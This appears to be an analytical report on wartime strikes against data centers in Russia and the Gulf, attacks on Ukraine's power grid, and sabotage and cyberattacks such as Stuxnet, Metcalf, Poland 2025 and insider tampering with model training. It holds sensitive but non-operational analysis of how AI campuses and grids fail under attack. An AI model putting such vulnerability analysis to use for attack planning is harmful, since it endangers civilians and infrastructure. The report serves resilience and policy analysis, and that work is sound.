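Yandex said little about the state of its hardware. T-invariant reported in mid-October that all three of Yandex's supercomputers were out of service indefinitely. One of them, Chervonenkis, is Russia's most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputer and ranked 19th in the world before the 2022 invasion. Four computing specialists interviewed by the outlet were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. They pointed mainly to the cooling system.

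Yandex's data centers use direct free cooling, which saves the electricity that chillers would need. Fans draw in outside air, push it through filters and blow it past the servers. If something is burning nearby, the air may carry soot and ash. Fine particles then settle on the circuit boards, even in rooms the fire never reached. Carbon conducts electricity, and the metal tracks on the boards are so close together that a particle can bridge two of them and cause a short circuit. Smoke can also corrode the metal.

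The specialists inferred this from the design. They could not say how much soot had reached the boards, and said that much depended on the condition of the filters. Yandex had said in the summer that it was adding liquid cooling to its existing buildings. The specialists said that liquid-cooled parts are better protected in a fire, but doubted that the company had finished the work everywhere.

If they are right, cleaning the equipment could take months and replacing the ruined Nvidia chips could take years. American export controls bar Nvidia from selling such chips to Russia, so Yandex would have to buy them through intermediaries or do without. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Russia's AI industry was already struggling to obtain chips and electricity before October.

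Mikhail Klimarev, head of an activist group called the Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". T-invariant warned that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan as early as November. Both claims depend on most of the supercomputers' chips being beyond saving, which Yandex has not confirmed. If losing three machines in two buildings could change Russia's standing in AI, its stock of AI hardware was small.

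### How quickly Yandex recovered

By November 11, a month after the last strike on Yandex, Russian companies had restored most of the services that failed, according to The Moscow Times. The newspaper put the damaged facilities at roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, but that figure comes from its October 12 article, published before the attacks on the Sberbank and VKontakte sites, so it may cover only Yandex. The Russian business daily *Kommersant* estimated that full repairs would take up to six months, The Moscow Times reported. Most of the experts in ABC News' report expected them to take months, if not years.

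These figures are easier to reconcile when services, buildings and chips are considered separately. A company can restore its taxi app within weeks by moving it to other servers and postponing less urgent work. Repairing a data center's walls, power supply and cooling takes longer. Even after those repairs, an AI training machine may stand idle because its owner cannot find chips. Russia could therefore have largely recovered by November, as some people said then, even if its AI program had lost years, as others said.

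On November 10 Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in its cloud. The remaining 2.84% was lost because the equipment was critically damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The Moscow Times treats these percentages as shares of the data that the strikes affected, which would mean that Yandex lost less than 2.84% of all the data in its cloud. Yandex said customers who had used backups kept all their files, according to Ananyeva's *Yandex reports the loss of 2.84% of Yandex Cloud data* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Vesti. The company also said it would now switch on backups by default for new virtual machines, the rented software computers on which cloud customers run their programs.

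### Backups, copies abroad and repeated hits

The best-documented cases differ in how many sites the attacker hit, where the owner or its customers kept copies of data, and how long repairs have taken.

| | Sites hit | Copies elsewhere | Data known to be lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in the UAE | Two of three zones, both in the first attacks | In other regions, if customers had made them | Data held only in one zone | Still replacing equipment after six months |
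| AWS in Bahrain | One zone in March, a second in April | In other regions, if customers had made them | Data held only in the region | Next update due in early 2027 |
| Yandex | Three of six data centers in four days | Backups on Yandex's own platform, inside Russia | 2.84%, where customers had no backups | Most services back in about a month, full repair up to six months by one estimate |
| Datagroup | One site damaged in September, one destroyed in October | Backup sites | No figure published | Services continued, destroyed site will not reopen |

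Physical damage to a data center is a poor guide to how much its users lose, at least when they have copies and somewhere else to run them. Datagroup had the worst damage at a single site, but the effects on its customers were among the mildest. AWS's buildings in the UAE were still standing, but AWS could not run the region normally for months.

How much data was lost depended mostly on backups. AWS and Yandex both said the permanent losses were of data that customers had kept in only one place. Most customers of each company permanently lost little or no data, even after attacks larger than the company had planned for. Backups do less to keep services running. A bank in Dubai can keep a copy of its records in Frankfurt, safe from drones over Dubai, but to restore service it still has to rent servers, load the data and redirect its customers. Regulators may not allow it to move the data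 abroad at all.

Ukraine had arranged earlier to keep critical data on servers in allied European countries, which helped to limit the damage, according to ABC News. Russia requires companies to store data at home, so Yandex's backups were within range of the same drones as the originals. Customers with backups were fortunate that Ukraine did not hit the backup sites. RUSI argues that the Gulf strikes also weaken the security case for keeping data inside a country's borders, though moving it to American cloud companies is also risky once those companies become targets.

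Keeping copies of data abroad also had limits for Ukraine. Households in Kyiv lost their connections when strikes damaged local exchanges and network equipment, which servers in Germany could not replace. Having many separate providers and routes inside the city helped protect users there.

The number of sites hit before repairs finished mattered in both Russia and the Gulf. Yandex was in nearly the same position as the hypothetical firm that lost three of its six sites and was left short by a third of its capacity. That firm would lose about ten days of full output if the shortfall lasted a month, and two months of output if it lasted the six months that *Kommersant* gave for full repair. Yandex's sites were not equal and its real reserve is unknown, so its actual loss could be well above or below this range. In Bahrain the attacks were a month apart, and AWS had not repaired the first zone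 when it lost the second.

The slow repairs in the Gulf may be due as much to the war as to the difficulty of rebuilding data centers. AWS has little reason to install expensive new servers where Iran has promised to strike again, and Markovic considers further attacks likely. Yandex could not wait as AWS has, because it had no regions abroad to which it could send its Russian customers. An attacker can lengthen repairs during a war by remaining a threat, and a company would probably have rebuilt the UAE zones sooner in peacetime.

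### What carries over to the largest AI sites

None of these sites trained frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. AWS's Gulf regions sold general cloud services, and Kyiv's data centers mostly carried websites, television and internet traffic. Yandex's supercomputers came closest, since the company used them for AI, but its models never rivaled the leading American or Chinese ones.

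Frontier AI campuses are vulnerable in the same way as the data centers already attacked, because they also have cooling and power equipment outdoors. Their size gives them some protection, since an attack that disables a single cloud building might stop only part of a campus that draws 1,000 megawatts. The closed liquid cooling loop at Microsoft's Fairwater sites probably leaves the chips less exposed to soot than Yandex's were, but damage to the chiller plant could still stop undamaged chips.

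Model weights should survive about as well as customer data that has been backed up, since copies are cheap to keep. An attacker who wanted to erase a finished model would have to find and destroy every copy.

A frontier AI developer would find it much harder to replace lost computing capacity than the Gulf's banks did. The banks needed a modest number of ordinary servers, which AWS had in Europe, but a frontier training run needs one of the few very large clusters, and those are usually busy. The owner of a destroyed frontier campus would be more like Yandex, whose data was intact and whose everyday services ran elsewhere while its supercomputers stood idle. An American company could at least buy new chips, though it would have to compete with other developers for them.

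In the UAE, the authorities cut electricity to two clusters because of a fire, and AWS counted the loss of power among the main effects of the strikes. Some of the largest AI sites also differ from ordinary cloud data centers in having much less backup power, so an attack on the electricity supply could shut them down without hitting the campus.

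## What Ukraine's power grid shows about attacks on electricity

Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity supply with missiles and drones since October 2022, in one of the longest campaigns against a civilian power system. The campaign shows how much damage a grid can absorb, which parts are slow to restore, and what an AI data center might face if its outside supply were attacked. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy counted 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience*. Hackers had caused blackouts in Ukraine years before this campaign, but missiles and drones have done far more damage.

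### How a high-voltage grid works and fails

A transformer beside each power plant raises the voltage of its electricity before it enters the high-voltage lines. Other transformers lower the voltage in stages for factories, data centers and homes. High voltage reduces the energy that the lines lose as heat. The power a line delivers equals voltage times current, so at ten times the voltage it needs a tenth of the current to deliver the same power. The heat loss grows with the square of the current, so it falls to a hundredth. The lines meet at substations, which hold large transformers and the switchgear that connects and disconnects each line.

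A grid stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. If supply falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. If the frequency drops too far, power plants disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage and can black out a whole country. Grid operators prevent this by cutting off some customers first, usually in rotation.

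When a grid loses a power plant, the whole system runs short of energy. Operators can share out the shortage, but engineers may need months or years to replace turbines and boilers. Losing a substation can cut power to a city even when power plants elsewhere have electricity to spare. Maxim Timchenko, who runs DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, makes this point in EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026). One district of Kyiv, with 260,000 people, depends on a single high-voltage substation and one heat and power plant.

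Crews can often repair substations quickly by replacing switchgear or routing power around the damage. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) found that Ukrainian crews often restored transmission equipment within hours or days. Replacing a destroyed large transformer takes much longer, unless the operator has a compatible spare.

### Five winters of attacks

In the autumn of 2022 Russia concentrated its attacks on high-voltage substations. Stubbe and colleagues believe that it wanted to disrupt the grid rather than destroy it, so that it could restore power quickly after occupying the country. At their peak that autumn, blackouts affected 30 to 40% of Ukraine's territory and left Kyiv without power for four to eight hours a day, according to *Ukraine's battered energy facilities and their lessons* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

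From the second winter, Russia also systematically attacked thermal and hydroelectric power plants, which take longer to restore. The attacks grew larger, and one in late August 2024 involved more than 200 missiles and drones, according to the IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024). Most of the capacity figures below come from the IEA's *Ukraine’s Energy Security* (2025), and the last comes from Stubbe and colleagues. The figures cover power plants that operators can turn up on demand, which excludes most solar and wind.

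| Date | Capacity (gigawatts) | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 38 | |
| After the first year of war | 19 | Russia occupied, destroyed or damaged half the capacity |
| After spring 2024 | 12 | Concentrated attacks on power plants |
| Before winter 2024–25 | about 15 | Repairs |
| Before winter 2025–26 (expected) | 17.6 | Further repairs and new capacity |
| During winter 2025–26 | 10.5–12 | New attacks |

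Ukraine survived the first year's losses because it had started with about twice the capacity it needed. The 19 gigawatts left roughly matched the following winter's peak demand of 18 gigawatts. With almost no spare capacity, each further gigawatt lost could mean a gigawatt less for customers in cold weather.

A mild winter then gave Ukraine some relief. The IEA had warned in December 2024 that peak demand might reach 18.5 gigawatts and leave a deficit of up to 6 gigawatts, but demand peaked at only 16.5. By the summer of 2025 Ukraine was exporting more electricity than it imported. In September Russia launched its largest air attack of the war to that point, and on October 10 another attack cut power to 800,000 residents of Kyiv. In 2025 the average Ukrainian household spent 1,951 hours without power, more than a fifth of the year.

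In the winter of 2025–26, Russia concentrated its strikes on large cities and their heating systems. In mid-January, demand was 18 gigawatts and working capacity was about 11. Imports could cover roughly two gigawatts of the shortfall. If the remaining shortfall had been shared equally around the clock, each customer would have lost power for nearly seven hours a day. In practice, some areas, including parts of Kyiv, went without power for 17 hours or more. The average outage across the regions that Stubbe and colleagues tracked reached almost 12 hours on February 8, then fell below two hours within about a month.

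In June 2026 DTEK's CEO, Timchenko, expected Ukraine's energy system to be better prepared for the next winter, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Energy Infrastructure Better Prepared for Winter, DTEK CEO Says* (2026). But Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter* reports that Russia attacked energy sites 76 times in one week of October, just after President Trump had announced an "energy ceasefire", and that one night's strikes cut off at least 550,000 families. By late November Ukraine had stopped exporting electricity and relied increasingly on imports, according to Shakhova's *Ukraine stops electricity exports as Russian attacks strain power grid* (2026). EconoTimes reports that many of the damaged power plants will stay offline until at least next summer.

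On December 4, the grid operator extended round-the-clock outages to most regions (Vivdych, 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*). These outages presumably rotate among customers, since the operator normally publishes hourly schedules. But repairs are still quick in some places. By the next day, the Dnipropetrovsk region was returning to scheduled outages after a large-scale blackout (Ukrinform, 2026, *Dnipropetrovsk region returns to outage schedules after a large-scale blackout*).

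### What kept the grid running

Fast repairs did the most to shorten blackouts. Ukrainian energy companies kept their own engineers and technicians instead of hiring contractors, trained them for several jobs, and stored equipment on site. The work is dangerous, and Stubbe and colleagues report that more than 300 energy workers have died since 2022. Crews restored power to almost 15 million customers in November 2026, according to h.ua's *Russia has carried out over 40 strikes on Ukraine's energy sector in three days of winter* (2026). That figure probably counts some households several times.

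Ukraine could use donated spare parts quickly only if they matched its grid. Lithuania gave it two large transformers that crews could install immediately, because both countries had inherited the same Soviet voltage levels. Much of the other donated equipment needed extra engineering first. Ukraine has since set up a national reserve of transformers. Russia is now making similar preparations against Ukrainian strikes. Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* that Russia's energy minister called the grid stable but also listed mobile generators and stockpiles of equipment.

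Ukraine protects its energy sites at three levels:

- **Level 1** uses sandbags, nets, concrete and other barriers to stop debris and limit damage from nearby explosions.
- **Level 2** surrounds key equipment with stronger concrete structures and adds electronic defenses against drones.
- **Level 3** puts equipment underground or in shelters that can survive a direct missile hit.

In tests, the first two levels reduced damage from indirect hits by about half. Ukraine has built little at the third level, because adding it to an existing site is slow and very expensive. Stubbe and colleagues estimate that an underground substation costs about three times as much as an ordinary one. Tokyo and Zurich have underground substations for very high voltages, but nobody has yet put an entire 750-kilovolt substation underground, and Ukraine's most important substations operate at that voltage.

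Ukraine joined its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, a few weeks after the invasion, and can now count on having the capacity to import 2,100 megawatts in winter. Until January 17, 2026, imports averaged only 775 megawatts because a limit on wholesale electricity prices made it unattractive for traders to sell to Ukraine. Imports rose to more than 1,700 megawatts after the government raised the limit to about €300 per megawatt-hour. Much of this power stays in the west because the lines running east cannot carry it all, though shortages are usually worst in the east.

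Small local power sources have survived better than big plants. Russia has damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralized generating capacity but only 7% of its distributed capacity, which includes rooftop solar panels and small gas generators. The IEA says this is because small sites are harder to find and more expensive to attack one by one. Part of the gap may also exist because Russia chose to attack bigger targets, since destroying a small generator achieves little.

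Local power also keeps essential services going when the grid fails. On January 14, 2026, the water company in Mykolaiv used solar panels and batteries to run its pumps through a blackout of about 12 hours. The solar panels supplied only about 17% of the electricity the system needed in the first half of January, so the batteries had to charge from the grid between blackouts. Small sources have not replaced the lost power plants. *Records but no stability* (Bondarenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine increased its share of renewable generation by 16%, but that this is not enough for the winter. A former head of the grid operator called the program a virtual failure.

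Ukraine also still has three working nuclear power plants, which provided about half of its generating capacity in late 2025. Russia attacks other power plants but has avoided attacking the reactors, presumably because doing so could release radiation. Ukraine gives priority to defending the substations that connect the reactors to the grid.

### What wore it down

Russia has repeatedly struck sites that Ukraine had just repaired. It destroyed the Trypilska thermal power plant in spring 2024, Ukraine rebuilt it, and 19 drones severely damaged it in September 2025. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* that by November 2026 repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish the previous repairs. Russia has also hit the same place twice in quick succession, which endangers the crews who arrive after the first strike. Ukraine's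 energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, says Russia attacks these crews deliberately. Repeated strikes therefore lengthen repair time even when each one destroys no more than the last.

The IEA concludes that air defense gives a grid the best protection, but Ukraine is running short of it. Concrete can protect a transformer from fragments, but Ukraine depends on a few expensive systems, especially the American Patriot, to stop ballistic missiles. ABC News reports that the American war with Iran has drained stocks of Patriot interceptors and that Russia stepped up its attacks to take advantage. Each wave of attacks uses up interceptors, so a grid that survived one winter may do worse in the next with the same equipment. In November 2025, the Ukrainian government authorized energy companies to form their own air defense units.

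Equipment shortages slow repairs after attacks. Stubbe and colleagues call spare parts for high-voltage transformers and switchgear one of the main bottlenecks, because world markets are tight and orders take a long time to arrive. Ukraine has an experienced transformer manufacturer, but expanding production would take money, skilled workers and protection from missiles. Building data centers adds to the demand for this equipment. Song and colleagues describe finished data centers that cannot connect to the grid because transformers and cables take so long to obtain. A country that lost many transformers in a war would have to compete for replacements with companies building AI campuses.

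### Will and war effort

Some advocates of air power have argued that cutting off electricity can break a people's will to fight. Russia's campaign seems partly based on that theory. In the Huxiu article, Wang Nengquan lists the campaign's aims as weakening arms production, making civilians suffer so that the government will negotiate, and diverting Ukrainian resources. Wang concludes that the attacks caused great humanitarian harm but failed to force Ukraine to submit. Ukraine has fought through four winters of blackouts and entered a fifth. This is strong evidence against the theory, though the blackouts may still have influenced what Ukrainians would accept in a settlement.

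The effect on Ukraine's war effort is harder to judge. The government suspended statistical reporting when the invasion began and allowed it to resume only in June 2025, so for more than three years nobody published separate figures for industry's energy use. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much arms production was lost to the blackouts. The attacks have also led Ukraine to use scarce interceptors to defend power plants, and the article in Huxiu cites an estimate of nearly $91 billion for restoring and rebuilding the energy sector over the next decade.

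Earlier air campaigns give the theory little support. In 1991 an American-led coalition knocked out most of Iraq's electricity supply, but Iraq left Kuwait only after a ground offensive. NATO attacked Serbia's grid in May 1999, and Serbia agreed to leave Kosovo about a month later. By then it had also lost Russia's diplomatic backing and faced a possible invasion, so the blackouts can explain only part of its decision. The Allied attacks on German oil did weaken Germany's war effort by cutting its fuel supply. Ukraine's recent attacks on Russian refineries have the same aim and have caused a severe fuel crisis.

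A frontier AI project depends on electricity more directly than an army does. To stop the project, an attacker would have to keep power from a particular group of chips for months, but would not need to break anyone's will.

### Powering an AI campus in wartime

The largest AI campuses would be very hard to supply from a damaged grid. At its estimated peak of 1,240 megawatts, Amazon's New Carlisle campus would use roughly a ninth of Ukraine's working capacity in January 2026, or more than half of what Ukraine could import. A government rationing electricity could keep such a campus running only by cutting off homes or factories, which it might do for a military project but probably not to run a chatbot service.

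A few short blackouts would do little harm to a training run, but with power for only half of each day, a run planned for 100 days would take at least 200. The sudden loss of large users can also disturb the grid. Song and colleagues note that frequency and voltage can swing sharply when a disturbance makes data centers disconnect and later reconnect. A strike on one line could therefore cause problems well beyond it in a region with many data centers.

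Grid operators are already encouraging data centers to bring their own power, because supply is short. Since December 2025, Ireland's operator has required new data centers above a certain size to have generation on site or nearby. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, plans to connect customers faster if they bring their own generation. On-site generation would also help a data center keep running during attacks on the public grid.

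Each source of on-site power brings its own weaknesses:

- **Gas turbines** can run a campus indefinitely, but only while the pipeline delivers. Attacks in early 2025 cost Ukraine 40% of its gas production. It restored the losses by the autumn, then lost almost 60% in October.
- **Diesel generators** need huge amounts of fuel. At about four kilowatt-hours per liter, a one-gigawatt campus would burn six million liters a day, or some 200 tanker trucks. Diesel is practical for a few days' outage but not for a winter of them.
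- **Batteries** respond instantly but soon run out. DTEK's battery system, spread over six sites in Ukraine, stores 400 megawatt-hours. That is 24 minutes' worth of electricity for a one-gigawatt campus.

Solar panels need no fuel and are easy to replace one at a time. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, advocates data center campuses that start without a grid connection. They would get about 90% of their electricity from solar panels and 10% from gas, with batteries for the night. A campus using 500 megawatts continuously would need about five million panels covering 19.7 square miles, nearly the area of Manhattan. Reinhardt estimates it would cost $25–30 billion to build and equip, and acknowledges that nobody has proved the approach at this scale.

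An attacker would struggle to destroy that many panels. But the gas generators and batteries would together occupy only 0.16 square miles, and without them the campus would have no reliable power after dark. A campus with no grid connection also has no backup if its own equipment fails. The safest arrangement in wartime would combine several power sources, but the owner would have to buy, maintain and defend all of them.

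### Striking the grid or the data center

Attacks on a power grid usually harm far more civilians than attacks on a data center. In January 2026, more than 5,500 residential buildings in Kyiv had no heat as temperatures fell to around minus 20 degrees Celsius. A UN commission has accused Russia of crimes against humanity over its strikes on energy facilities. The data center strikes of 2026 interrupted banking, taxis and internet access, which people can also need urgently, but did not cut off heat or water.

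An attack on the grid also has a less certain effect on AI than a direct hit on a data center campus. The campus may have its own generators, the grid operator may give it priority, and crews may restore power within days. The chips usually survive an outage, so work can resume once power returns. A direct hit can ruin chips that the owner cannot replace, and ABC News reports that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can cause lasting damage.

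Russia used tens of thousands of drones against Ukraine's energy system in 2025. A data center with no backup power and the same outages as the average household would have been down for 22% of the year. By contrast, Ukraine put all three of Yandex's supercomputers out of service by striking two sites. The comparison is imperfect, because Russia was trying to disable a country rather than a few buildings, but it suggests that attacking a national grid is a very inefficient way to stop an AI project.

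A data center campus that depends on one substation is an exception. Losing that substation's large transformers could shut the campus down for months if it had no spares or other power supply, while most of its neighbors kept their power. The chips would be intact, and the owner could restart them once replacement transformers arrived.

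## Sabotage and cyberattacks short of open war

The strikes on data centers in 2026 all took place in wars already under way. States at peace can also damage each other's infrastructure through sabotage, which includes secret physical attacks, cyberattacks and tampering with equipment. Sabotage differs from a military strike in that the attacker can deny it, the victim may be able to reverse its effects, and it may go unnoticed or pass for an accident. Few operations have all three features. For example, rifle fire at a transformer is obviously deliberate, but the police may never find out who fired.

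Deniability protects the attacker from retaliation. Radar can usually show where a missile came from, but investigators may need months to connect a cyberattack with a government, and their best evidence may come from spies they do not want to expose. Deniability can also suit the victim, because a government with suspicions but no public proof is under less pressure to start a war it does not want.

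A government has less reason to retaliate if its power plant restarts the same day than if it loses the plant and its staff. But a reversible attack also gains the attacker less, because the rival's AI project can resume as soon as engineers restore the equipment.

If the victim never notices the sabotage, it neither retaliates nor fixes the cause, so a small effect can continue for months. But secret damage cannot serve as a warning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which works only if the other side knows about the threat.

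### Cyberattacks on power in Ukraine and Poland

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* says the outage lasted up to six hours in some areas. The attackers had begun studying their target about six months earlier, according to an industry report summarized by the American law firm Hunton. Operators had to switch to manual control to restore power, and the attack hampered their work long afterwards. By comparison, the average Ukrainian household lost power for almost six hours a day during the missile and drone attacks of 2025.

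A second cyberattack, in December 2016, cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption, according to *Industroyer*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center. Power returned after just over an hour. The security firm Dragos at first thought that the attackers might have been testing their software, because they left many of its functions unused. SecurityWeek reports that a Dragos researcher later concluded that the attackers had wanted wider outages and physical damage. If the researcher is right, most of the operation failed.

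On December 29, 2025, in snow and bitter cold, attackers targeted more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. The attackers had spent a long time inside the heat plant's network, but security software blocked their destructive program when they tried to run it, and no customers lost heat or power.

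The same morning, a steam turbine stopped at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, and the staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake. They restarted the plant quickly and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* says that the team suspected a cyberattack because of the others that day, and that the analysis took more than three months. Without those other attacks, the stoppage might still be blamed on the contractor. The attackers had destroyed evidence along their whole route. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct events only because one device had kept its records.

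### Centrifuges, transformers and cables

Stuxnet, a computer program, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Centrifuges spin very fast and often break, so the damage passed for ordinary malfunction. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them within months. American officials told *The New York Times* that the sabotage had set Iran back 18 months to two years, but some experts doubted this because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. Researchers discovered the program in June 2010 after it had spread to computers far from Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged it.

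Nobody has published Stuxnet's budget, but Rebecca Slayton estimated in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that the operation very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She also found that both sides probably valued the outcome at about a hundred times what they spent, so the cost would hardly have deterred the attackers.

Physical sabotage can take less preparation than a cyberattack and do damage that takes longer to repair. In April 2013, gunmen fired rifles at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 large transformers. The damage cost about $15 million and took 27 days to repair. The utility avoided a major blackout by routing power around the substation, but a data center campus with no other supply could have been down for most of a month. More than a decade later, the authorities had not publicly identified the gunmen.

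In January 2026, arsonists burned power cables in southwest Berlin and cut off electricity to about 45,000 households in freezing weather. The grid operator needed about four days to reconnect everyone. A far-left group claimed responsibility, so a foreign state was probably not behind the attack, but a state could cause the same damage and let local extremists take the blame.

Even when investigators know exactly what broke, they may not know whether someone broke it deliberately. The Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia failed on December 25, 2024, and took about six months to repair. Finnish authorities seized a tanker carrying Russian fuel on suspicion that it had dragged its anchor across the cable. The ship's officers denied doing so deliberately, and in October 2025 a Finnish court dismissed the case because the court lacked jurisdiction.

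China appears to have prepared to attack American utilities. In February 2024, American security agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organizations, and had been inside some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, since their choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denies involvement. The evidence of the intrusions is stronger than the evidence of their purpose, and the hackers are not known to have caused any outage.

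### Estimates of how exposed AI data centers are

The best-known estimate comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which describes a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could shut a $2 billion data center for more than six months. Former special forces soldiers who toured one site in November 2024 estimated the cost. That site's head of security gave the repair time as "A year? Six months at least." The firm removed the details of the attack before publication, so outsiders can't check either figure. According to the study, cheap additions to the site could block the simplest versions of the attack.

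According to Epoch AI's cost model, a $2 billion data center would have about a twentieth of the computing power of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, so losing one would remove only a small part of a leading AI company's compute. The same kind of attack might do much more harm at a larger campus, because many critical components have waiting lists of several years.

There is little public evidence that anyone has tried to attack an AI data center. Perrigo writes in the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that Harris and Harris learned of one failed attack on a data center component, which would have taken the site offline for months if it had succeeded. Neither the company nor the attacker is publicly known.

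Employees could sabotage a model without damaging any equipment. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of tampering with AI models, notes that junior researchers and engineers work directly with training data and model weights and attract less attention than executives. They could make a model less capable or less reliable, or make it waste computing time. According to the study, states are the most likely attackers, though the risk of being caught restrains them.

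The best-documented case involved an intern rather than a state. In October 2024, the Chinese company ByteDance said it had dismissed the intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. The company denied reports that the losses ran to tens of millions of dollars.

Hidden sabotage is unlikely to cause a long delay. Delaney counts an attack as effective if it sets a project back by at least six months. To delay a two-year project that long, a saboteur would have to cut its speed by a fifth throughout. Engineers would probably notice, because they measure how much useful work their chips do. They could mistake a smaller slowdown for the ordinary faults of a very large cluster. Falsified test results might do more harm, because researchers could spend months on an idea that does not work.

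Contractors and other tenants could also sabotage a shared data center. Lawfare reports that more than 90% of public data centers rent space to several customers, and that short-term contractors constantly replace servers in them. Someone with regular access could install altered parts. However, Lawfare mainly discusses spying, and these shared buildings hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Fewer outsiders have access to a campus built for a single AI company.

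Saboteurs could also alter equipment before it is delivered. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when it is switched off. They expect China to try to infiltrate the company, but offer no evidence that it has succeeded. They also write that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that saboteurs could exploit and, citing a television network's news report, that some Chinese transformers are known to have contained hidden electronics. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the American government map these supply chains and discourage companies from buying the components from China.

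A supplier country can slow a rival down without tampering with any equipment. Harris and Harris expect China to deliver generators and transformers more and more slowly as it keeps more for itself, and to use high demand as the excuse. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest that a rival could also use propaganda to strengthen local opposition to data centers and the power projects that supply them. Both methods would be very hard to prove, because shortages and local protests already delay data centers.

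### Cheap and deniable, but probably brief

A state that is not at war with its rival is more likely to choose sabotage than a missile strike, partly because the punishment for sabotage has been mild. In July 2026, Britain and the European Union formally blamed the Polish attacks on Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). They announced sanctions over a wider Russian cyber campaign, and France said it would summon the Russian ambassador, according to CBS News' *France to summon Russia's ambassador*. Missiles fired at the same power plants could have started a war with NATO.

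*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether leaders would dare to sabotage a rival's AI projects aggressively, since most past sabotage took place in wartime. Stuxnet and the attacks on Poland are exceptions, but Iran and Poland were weaker than the countries that presumably attacked them. An attack on American or Chinese AI would carry a greater risk of retaliation.

Another question in the study is whether sabotage can be repeated. A cyberattack usually reveals how the attackers got in, and the victim can then keep them out. CERT Polska published its findings, so grid operators in other countries can now fix the same weakness. An attacker with a single route into a rival's data center therefore has reason to save it for the most important moment. But if the attacker waits too long, a routine upgrade may close the route.

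Saboteurs also have limited control over the effects of their attacks. Stuxnet spread far beyond its target, the Polish plant's software stopped the attack, and the 2016 attack on Kyiv may have done much less than its planners wanted. Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers cannot have speed, strong effects and control at once. An operation that must work quickly, for example, is likely to be weaker or less predictable.

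Physical damage to equipment that is slow to replace could cause longer delays than these cyberattacks did. But holding back a country with dozens of large AI sites would take many attacks, and each one could reveal who was behind it. If a saboteur has an 80% chance of staying unidentified after each attack, the chance of staying unidentified through ten is about 11%. The real chance could be lower, because a series of similar failures would make investigators suspicious.

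Sabotage is most dangerous to an AI project that depends on one campus or one substation, or that leads its rival by only weeks. It is unlikely to hold back a large national AI program for years.

### When an accident looks like an attack

Engineers have often repaired the damage from sabotage long before any government formally said who was responsible, and in some cases no government ever has.

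| Incident | Time to repair | Formal attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Power back within six hours | American charges against Russian officers in 2020 |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Power back in just over an hour | The same charges in 2020 |
| Natanz, 2009–10 | Months | None |
| Metcalf, 2013 | 27 days | None |
| Poland, 2025 | No supply lost, one plant stopped briefly | Britain and the EU blamed the FSB after six months |

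Governments may suspect someone much sooner. Ukraine blamed Russia within days of the 2015 attack. But early suspicions can differ, even among experts. The security company ESET linked the Polish attacks with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska named a different group, which analysts link to Russia's FSB (The Hacker News, 2026). The disagreement made little difference to how Europe responded because both groups were linked to Russia, but it would matter far more if the evidence pointed to two different countries.

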